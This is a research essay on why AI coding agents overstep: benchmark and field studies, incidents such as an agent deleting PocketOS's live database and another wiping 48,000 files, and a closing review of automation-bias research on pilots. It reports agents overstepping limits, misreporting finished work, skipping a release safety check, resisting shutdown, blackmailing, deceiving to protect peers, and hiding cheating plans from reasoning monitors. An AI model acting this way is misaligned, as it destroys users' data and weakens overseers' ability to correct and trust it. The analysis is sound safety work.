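Most benchmarks of overreach don't account for agents that stop early. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, by Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, is an exception. The researchers gave agents 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the program alone, except perhaps for its tests and documentation. Depending on the model and harness, agents made needless changes in 35–65% of cases.

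The researchers then took 150 tasks and applied a failed repair by a weaker model. The bug was still there, so changing nothing was now the wrong response. Sonnet 4.6 made a meaningful edit in only 29.3% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in about 23%. Sonnet 4.6 fixed the bug in 8.7% of cases, compared with 27.3% on the same tasks without the failed repair. GPT-5.4 mini fixed it in 5.3%, compared with 24.4%.

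Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 35% of cases when the code was already right and in 29% when it was still wrong, so whether it edited seems to have had little to do with whether the code needed editing. A skipped check can explain both figures, because an agent that doesn't run the program to see whether the bug still occurs has to go by appearances, and a failed repair can look much like a real one. A simple bias toward action, which is how Gloaguen and colleagues describe the needless edits, can't explain both.

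Sonnet's runs on the already fixed code give this some support. When given only the bug report, the model tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 42.5% of runs. It did this in 49.2% of the runs where it rightly left the code alone, and in 30.0% of those where it made needless changes. It also checked the change history in 63.8% of the first group and 31.4% of the second.

But checking didn't always prevent needless edits. When the prompt told Sonnet to reproduce the bug first and then fix it, the model detected that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. Another version of the prompt added that if the bug was no longer present, the model should report this and change nothing. With that instruction, Sonnet detected the fix about as often, in 81.0% of runs, and left the code alone in 80.5%. So in many of the needless edits, the model had detected the fix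 and changed the code anyway, apparently because it inferred that the user wanted a change. The added instruction also made Sonnet less likely to edit the half-repaired code, which still needed work. The share of those cases in which it made an edit fell from 29.3% to 18.7%.

### What happens in real coding sessions?

Benchmark designers choose tasks in which something can go wrong and usually leave out the person who might step in. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead studied logs of 20,574 real sessions, which developers had made public. They used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. Human experts judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine.

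The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.3% of these episodes and misread what the developer wanted in 27.0%. It misreported its own work in 22.6%, typically by saying that something was finished or tested when it wasn't. In 10.2% it went beyond the request, for example by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. An episode can fall into more than one category. Misreporting, often a way of doing too little, was about twice as common as going beyond the request.

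Vague instructions also explain fewer of the problems than one might expect from the benchmarks. Tang and colleagues traced 15.4% of episodes to an underspecified instruction and 36.5% to an agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. Underspecification was prominent mainly in episodes where the agent had misread the developer's intent, accounting for 44.1% of them. In one such episode, the developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages to click through, but the agent built a page that kept scrolling.

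Agents rarely did damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work or finalising a release without confirmation. This happened in 11 episodes, or about one for every 1,870 sessions. In 8.4% of episodes the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, and in 90.5% it only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust.

This estimate is rough and may well be too low. The model's severity labels matched those of human experts in only 64% of a sample. The logs also leave out any damage that a developer discovered later or repaired without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues warn against crediting the agents with the good result, because the developers were catching mistakes as they happened. In 91.5% of the episodes where the log showed how things ended, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected.

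Collections of complaints err in the other direction. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild, discussed in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeager and rated 3.4% as severe. People are more likely to post about a lost database than about an unwanted edit. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the reports show that severe cases occur but can't be used to estimate how often.

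Benchmarks can't supply a rate for ordinary use either. They are good for comparisons that hold everything else fixed, such as a clear target against a vague one, or one harness against another. To turn their percentages into a rate for ordinary use, we would also need to know how often people give vague instructions, how often something valuable is within the agent's reach, and how often someone intervenes. Almost all of this evidence is also about software work, and none of these studies measures how often an agent oversteps when someone like Baude asks for help with a folder of documents.

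### Do newer models do better?

Ji and colleagues tested mostly small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and a larger model might guess better or ask more often. The ETH Zurich test included stronger models, such as Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, but none of them left code that had already been fixed alone in more than 67% of cases. Extra reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest.

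The results from real sessions are more hopeful. Tang and colleagues found that the number of episodes per developer message kept falling between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the decline may be due to a shift in the later logs toward command-line agents, which drew fewer objections per message than agents inside code editors. Among the remaining episodes, the share involving overreach fell, while the shares involving broken constraints and false reports rose.

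The broadest comparison of late-2026 models is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two models from Google's Gemini 4 family, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Given this wide spread, a model's developer is a better guide to its score than its release date.

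The test measures cheating, which differs from guessing at a vague instruction but involves some of the same behavior. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and filed no report. A model that seldom does this has presumably improved at staying within bounds. However, Gray Swan's scores don't separate clear requests from vague ones, so they can't show what GPT-6.2 Astra would do if a user told it to delete "the old one".

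Newer models have not improved on every test of staying within bounds, either. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated cybersecurity exercises with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

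## How does drift differ from deliberate wrongdoing?

The agent that launched an unsanctioned cyberattack and the agent that deleted a professor's syllabus both did something nobody had authorised, though the two kinds of misconduct seem very different. We can't tell from the actions alone why the agents took them, and the reason matters because the remedies differ. A clearer request will help if an agent misread the original, but it might only teach an agent with its own aim what to conceal.

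Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a system that vets a coding agent's commands, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The first is overeager help, where the agent understands what the user wants but takes more initiative than the user would approve of. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission.

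The second is an honest mistake about how much an action will affect, as when an agent assumes a shared resource is only for testing. The third is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The last is a goal of the agent's own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, although it tests every model for it before release.

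Real cases don't always fit one category. When a user told an agent "cancel my job", the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. This guess was drift, but if the agent believed the match was right, it may also have been honestly mistaken about whose job it was.

Drift covers overeager help and many honest mistakes. Anyone who wants to prevent the next incident has to tell the categories apart, but Anthropic's system doesn't, because it tries to block a dangerous action whatever the reason for it.

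### Four tests of intent

Four questions can help identify why an agent crossed a limit. Did it know it was crossing the limit? Whose goal did the act serve? Did the agent hide what it had done? Does the behaviour stop once the instruction is clear? The table gives the expected answers for each reason.

| Reason | Knew it was crossing a limit? | Whose goal? | Hid the act? | Does a clear instruction stop it? |
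|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager help | Sometimes | The user's | Rarely | Usually |
| Honest mistake | No | The user's | No | Not by itself |
| Planted instructions | Sometimes | An attacker's | If the attacker wants it hidden | Not reliably |
| A goal of its own | Usually | The agent's | Probably, if the user would object | Perhaps only while someone is watching |

Here, saying that an agent "knew" about a limit means only that the limit appeared in something the agent had read and, ideally, that the agent mentioned it before acting. What an agent writes afterwards is much weaker evidence, since it may only be a plausible reconstruction from the session record. Anthropic is wary even of what an agent writes beforehand, so its vetting system reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's prose. Otherwise, an agent could argue persuasively that the user had already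 approved the action. When Anthropic let the system read the agent's prose and the results of its commands, the system got worse at judging overeager actions.

An omission can also be mistaken for deliberate concealment. An agent that doesn't mention a silent fallback in its closing message may have left it out simply because nothing prompted the agent to include it. A false log entry would be much stronger evidence of deception than a missing one.

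Researchers can test whether a clear instruction stops the behavior by changing only the instruction. In one such test, a statement of scope nearly eliminated overreach in Qu and colleagues' hand-picked scenarios. But a failure to stop doesn't prove bad intent, because an agent that is honestly mistaken already believes it is obeying, and repeating the instruction more clearly won't correct it.

### Accident, negligence, recklessness and intent

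The law grades human wrongdoing on a similar scale. Suppose a removal worker clearing a garage throws out a box of family letters. If someone had sealed the box and labelled it "rubbish", the loss was an accident, because reasonable care would not have prevented it. If the box was unmarked and he didn't look inside, he was negligent. If he saw the letters, suspected the family wanted them, and threw them out anyway to finish by five, he was reckless. If he wanted the letters gone, he acted with intent.

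Much drift looks like negligence, since the agent has skipped a check that a careful person would have made. Overeager help can look like recklessness if the agent had read the rule it broke. An agent that follows planted instructions is more like a traveller who unknowingly carries a smuggler's parcel, so the relevant intent is that of whoever planted the instructions.

An agent that deletes a file because the file is in its way does so deliberately, but not necessarily to harm the user. Deliberate wrongdoing, in the sense that worries safety researchers, also requires the agent to have an aim that the user doesn't share.

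The comparison with law has several limits. Recklessness and intent depend on what the accused foresaw, and a model's written reasoning only partly shows what drives its behaviour. Some reasoning models notice that a question lacks a necessary figure and answer it anyway. We would call a person who did this reckless, but if a model was trained without a penalty for guessing, noticing the gap may have little effect on what it does next.

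A court has to decide what one person meant on one occasion, but a model given the same request ten times may behave well in nine runs and badly in the other, and it is hard to say which run shows what it intended. Researchers can, however, rerun the request with one detail changed, which a court cannot do with a defendant's actions.

The law grades states of mind largely to decide whom to blame and how much. An AI agent can't pay damages or serve a sentence, so in practice the question is whether to blame the people or companies behind it, such as the developer who released it or the company that gave it access to a live system. They may have been negligent even if the agent's error was equivalent to an accident.

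### PocketOS

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). The company recovered its data two days later.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself and received what he called a written confession. The agent wrote, "you never asked me to delete anything," and said it had acted on its own to fix a credential mismatch. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, reportedly including one against destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission.

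The agent was apparently pursuing the user's goal, since it was trying to remove an obstacle to a routine task. When asked directly, it didn't deny what it had done, but volunteering the information would have been stronger evidence of openness.

It is harder to say whether the agent knew it was crossing a limit. If the rule was in its instructions, the agent had read it, but the confession doesn't show that the rule played any part in its reasoning during the deletion. The agent wrote the confession afterward, with the rule and the result in front of it, when Crane was asking what had gone wrong. The rule does count against blaming everything on a vague request, since a fairly clear general instruction had apparently failed to stop the agent.

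Accounts of the incident differ on what the company had asked for and which credential the agent used, and both details affect how to judge it. If the company had supplied the credential for this job, the agent misused access it was supposed to have. If the agent found a credential meant for something else, it was working around an obstacle, much like the agent in Anthropic's log that searched for tokens. Either way, the agent's behavior is best described as overeager help, which is closer to recklessness than to accident.

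### The 48,000 files

A developer reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. This case depends on a detail of the Windows file system, which Antipov (2026) explains most fully in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted the live project.

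The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live. The script also damaged the project's local history, which could have helped restore the files, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

The evidence comes from the developer, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original Reddit post has disappeared. If the account is right, the tests point fairly clearly away from deliberate wrongdoing. Clearing the old mirror was a sensible step toward what the developer wanted. Destroying the live project served nobody's goal, including any the agent might have had, because it left nothing to mirror. The agent also reported the damage itself, telling the developer to stop and read because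 it had broken something, although the script had already finished.

A clearer instruction would probably not have helped. Even if the developer had written "delete nothing outside the mirror", the agent could have accepted this and run the same script, because it mistook the junctions for folders inside the mirror. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the error in the same way and adds that most of the agent's other work on the project had gone well. The agent didn't know that the junctions were links, but it could have found out by checking for links before it deleted anything. This makes the case an honest mistake in Anthropic's terms, and in legal terms negligence rather than an accident.

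OpenAI has described a similar error, in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted users' files in a handful of cases. According to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, which Willison (2026) reproduced in July, this most commonly happened when the model was trying to set up a temporary folder. It tried to change the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Users had typically given the agent full access, with no sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits what its commands can reach) and no automatic review. Sottiaux called the deletions "an honest mistake". OpenAI has an interest in describing them that way, but the description fits what happened, because deleting a temporary folder would have been harmless.

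### Does resisting shutdown show a will to survive?

Nobody can rerun the PocketOS deletion with a different instruction, but in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran this kind of test on behaviour that looked much more like an agent pursuing its own goal. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism when it could interrupt their work. The DeepMind team wanted to know whether those models were protecting themselves or had received conflicting instructions.

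In the team's version of the experiment, an agent collects maths problems one at a time by running a command, and must submit all its answers at the end. On the third problem, a message tells the agent that running the command again will shut down its machine. If it obeys the instruction to keep collecting problems, it can't finish the task. The team varied what the agent had read beforehand and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition.

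| What the agent was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| No shutdown until after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The measure counted anything other than running the command at once as a failure to comply, so even an agent that paused to list the files in its folder failed. The 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that the model attempted sabotage in the other 93% of runs. But even with the warning in the second row, it sometimes tried to sabotage the shutdown script by renaming it or removing its permission to run.

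The model's written reasoning supports the explanation that conflicting orders caused the resistance. When the model failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning referred to a need to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The result under the threat of replacement is especially informative because a drive to survive should have been strongest there. The same two priority instructions also stopped resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

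Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not end it, and when the DeepMind team tried them, they worked less well than the team's own. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete a simple task. How often they did so depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Oddly, models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

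The two groups largely agree that the models were trying to finish the task. There is more disagreement among other researchers about how reassuring that explanation is. An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, because almost any task is harder to complete after being switched off. The same reasoning could lead a more capable agent to gather access or avoid supervision for the sake of an ordinary task, and no user can forbid every such step in advance. The reply is that users can limit a goal that comes from their instructions, but could not limit one that the model carried from task to task. I would add that a clear instruction can show that the agent had no rival goal, but this doesn't make the original behaviour safe.

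Some behaviour is harder to explain by conflicting orders. In 2025 Anthropic placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and stated that the replacement had the same aims. The researchers thought the cause was probably a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the setup.

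Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception, without being told to, to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems, according to the OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026). Fortune (2026) relays two tentative explanations. The models may be imitating how people protect one another in their training text, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents. On either explanation, the deception served no goal of the user's, so these cases fail two of the tests that the PocketOS case passes.

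### Knowing shortcuts

Knowingly taking a shortcut falls between an honest mistake and a hostile plan. In another case from Anthropic's log, a safety check blocked a software release, and the agent ran the command again with an option that skipped the check. This is hard to call a misunderstanding, since the agent had to choose that option. Yet it was trying to complete the release that the user had asked for.

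Drift doesn't require ignorance, so this still counts as drift, though it is reckless. A case is harder to classify when the agent pursues a good score that the user doesn't care about for its own sake. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation worked.

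Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for telling drift from deliberate wrongdoing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model during training for reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but continued to cheat.

This makes hiding a less reliable test of deliberate wrongdoing. A developer who read only the written reasoning would have thought the model much better behaved than it was. But the model's silence about its shortcuts needn't have come from a plan to deceive, because training penalised mentioning them and would have favoured silence with or without such a plan. Developers have to check what a model did to find out whether it takes fewer shortcuts.

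### Mostly carelessness, or the start of something worse?

Some researchers expect AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a hidden goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by running models on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and asking whether they kept making the same error. They divided the error into two parts:

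error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose one agent always deletes four files too many. Its bias is 4 and its variance is 0, so its error is 16 and its incoherence is 0. Another agent deletes four too many half the time and four too few the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 16, which gives it the same error and an incoherence of 1. An agent with a stable goal of its own should look more like the first.

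Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repair and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Among runs of the same task, the longer ones were still more incoherent, although about as successful, so the effect wasn't only due to hard tasks taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

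These results are evidence against a single hidden goal causing most failures, at least in models of that generation. They are less reassuring about drift. The researchers chose tasks with well-defined right answers, where they believe training rewarded something close to what people wanted. They worry that where the two differ, the resulting bias would account for most of the error as models become more capable. Drift plausibly comes from such a difference, since a grader that doesn't penalize damage rewards the same kind of shortcut every time. An error can be consistent without being deliberate, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high.

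Other researchers worry about what rewarding shortcuts teaches a model. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which researchers told a model about ways to cheat graders, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, though the training tasks asked for none of this. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but some of the misconduct persisted in agentic work.

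One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. This suggests that the harm came less from the shortcut itself than from learning to do something the model understood to be forbidden. Because the researchers had given the model information on how to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to lead to the same result.

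The two findings are compatible because Hägele and colleagues measured how finished models fail, while the Anthropic experiment changed what a model learned in training. Even if most incidents today are careless, as PocketOS and the 48,000 files appear to be, training that rewards deliberate shortcuts could still make later models worse. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals more important.

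## What did research on pilots and operators find about over-reliance?

In the classic experiments on over-reliance, people who monitored a fairly reliable machine while doing other work often missed a large share of its failures. Researchers agree much more about this result than about whether those people were doing anything wrong.

### The jobs that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers may automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, yet leave that operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator she describes has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but is badly placed to do either. Her paper draws on other people's studies of industrial plants and flight decks, not on an experiment of her own.

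Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, whereas a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

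Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge passed on a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills. Even an expert needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to step in within seconds doesn't have time to.

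Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without thinking about them.

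A more basic difficulty is that companies usually install the computer because it makes these decisions better or faster than the operator. The operator therefore can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for its effects until they are too large to manage. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The silent fallbacks that Goedecke found in agents' code hide failures instead.

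She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she also recommended training operators in general problem-solving strategies. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise on the job.

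### Watching a machine while doing something else

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). They ran two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), appears to describe the first experiment in detail.

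In that experiment, 24 adults did three tasks at once. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched four meters for pointers that drifted away from the middle. A computer monitored the meters and corrected most malfunctions. When it missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to press the right key.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of that group and 9 of the 16 for the rest. In the other group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

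After the fourth block, the group whose computer varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed. The group whose computer had constant reliability kept missing far more of them. According to the 1993 paper, a substantial gap between the groups appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the meters to watch, they caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed.

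Surprisingly, people whose constant computer caught 9 malfunctions in each block and missed 7 were not significantly better at finding the missed ones than people whose computer caught 14 and missed 2. The researchers suggest that people form a view of a machine early on and stop revising it if the machine performs consistently, even if it is consistently mediocre, but that they keep revising it if the machine's performance changes.

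In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring, so every malfunction needed a human response. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

The instructions may well have lowered detection in general, because the researchers told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, though they also said that the computer was not completely reliable and needed supervision. Both groups got the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between them. The computer was also much less reliable than an airline would accept. The researchers suggested that complacency might matter even at 99% reliability or above, but they did not test this.

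### What an aid gains and what it costs

Everyone in that experiment had some automation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with a computer aid to people without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the method and gives the averages.

Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and map were always right.

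The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or about 41%. Those without it missed 0.18 of the same events, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said results like these should cause alarm about modern cockpits. But over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it. The table breaks down the average number of correct responses, with the smaller figures calculated from Skitka's averages.

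| What the aid did | Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on routine events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events the aid got wrong, a net gain of 5. Whether the aid helps overall depends on how much damage each kind of error does. If an error on one of those 12 events did twice as much damage as an error on a routine event, the loss would count as about 12 and the aid would do slightly more harm than good. In a cockpit or a live database, errors on the rare events where the aid fails may well do more damage.

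The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they believed it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Errors were more common among students who said the aid made them more accurate, and among those who said it let them offload responsibility for the task.

### Did two people do better than one?

Airliners have two pilots, and software teams often ask a second person to review a change. If two people watch independently, they should miss much less than one person would. An experiment in Skitka's report tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch.

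Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%. If each member of a pair had missed 31% independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). But the pairs did no better than students working alone. In the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that pairs were also just as likely to follow wrong instructions.

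One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort as part of a group. But the second student also had to do 75 multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. The experiment therefore shows that adding a busy second person doesn't help much, though one with nothing else to do might have helped more.

The evidence on professionals doesn't establish whether a second crew member reduces these errors. NASA ran a parallel study with real pilots and found both kinds of error too, but all of the pilots flew in two-person crews. Without solo pilots for comparison, the study could show only that a second professional doesn't eliminate the errors.

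In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in simulated flights with modern electronic displays. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more inclined to feel accountable, so it doesn't show that a sense of accountability can be instilled.

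Some pilots also described seeing cues that had never appeared, apparently because they expected them, so relying on people's own accounts of what they checked is risky. A reviewer who remembers seeing the right folder name in an approval prompt may be remembering the name they expected.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the use of automation, a person's voluntary decision to switch it on or off, from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse happens when designers and managers automate a job without enough thought for how this affects the people still working on it.

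Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a technically good alarm can produce them. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm detects every fault but also goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms are real. It is reasonable for an operator to learn from experience to ignore them, but the operator will then ignore the real ones too. Designers often forget to consider how rare the fault is when they set an alarm's sensitivity.

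People also reject automation for other reasons. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She linked this to skill and status, since a job reduced to watching is dull but still carries a lot of responsibility.

Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to mean something close to Bainbridge's earlier complaint that the operator's job becomes a by-product of what the engineers chose to automate. They argue that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. Poor monitoring is then partly the result of a decision someone else made, perhaps years earlier.

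### One explanation for both

The evidence for complacency and automation bias came from rather different experiments. Parasuraman's participants failed to look for a malfunction, while many of Skitka's followed an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

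A person can attend closely to only a few things at once, and manual tasks need constant attention. The target drifts away as soon as the person neglects the joystick, while the computer usually handles the meters without help, so the person attends more to the joystick. With complacency, the person checks the meters too rarely to notice the failure. With automation bias, the person may look at the instruments but not take in what they show, or give it too little weight against the machine's advice. In both cases, evidence that the machine is wrong has too little influence on what the person does.

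This fits the finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. It also fits another experiment in the 1992 report, in which people did better at some of their manual tasks while a computer handled another. But they reported only 50% of the automation's irregularities when it did the tracking, 40% when it monitored the meters, and 25% when it managed the fuel. Each group had just six people, so these percentages are rough.

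Skitka's results give less support to the idea that the aid freed attention for other work. Students who had the aid weren't significantly better with the joystick than those who didn't, and they didn't find the job easier or say they had made less effort. The aid seems to have changed how they looked for events without freeing much attention for anything else.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. This makes sense if the cause is limited attention. People who practice with a reliable machine mostly see it work, and each time they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping seems more sensible. Telling them to be careful doesn't give them more attention when they also have a joystick to operate.

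In the crew experiment, though, one kind of training did reduce some errors. Some students got ordinary instructions, others were told that they must verify everything the aid told them, and others learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The last group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. The order to verify made no significant difference (3.31), and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

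Training people about these errors reduced only one kind, following the aid's wrong instructions, and many of those errors remained. A wrong instruction on the screen can remind people of their training, but they get no such reminder when the aid fails to alert them to a problem.

Researchers still disagree on how to classify these errors. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) attribute errors to automation bias when people follow wrong advice, and to complacency when the automation fails to give advice. Parasuraman and Manzey count both as possible results of automation bias. Wickens and colleagues add that earlier comparisons of the two errors had not controlled for how much people expected each one. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss two explanations of the bias,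 mental shortcuts and excessive trust. Skitka's students fit the first explanation better, because they followed an aid even though they underestimated its reliability.

### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

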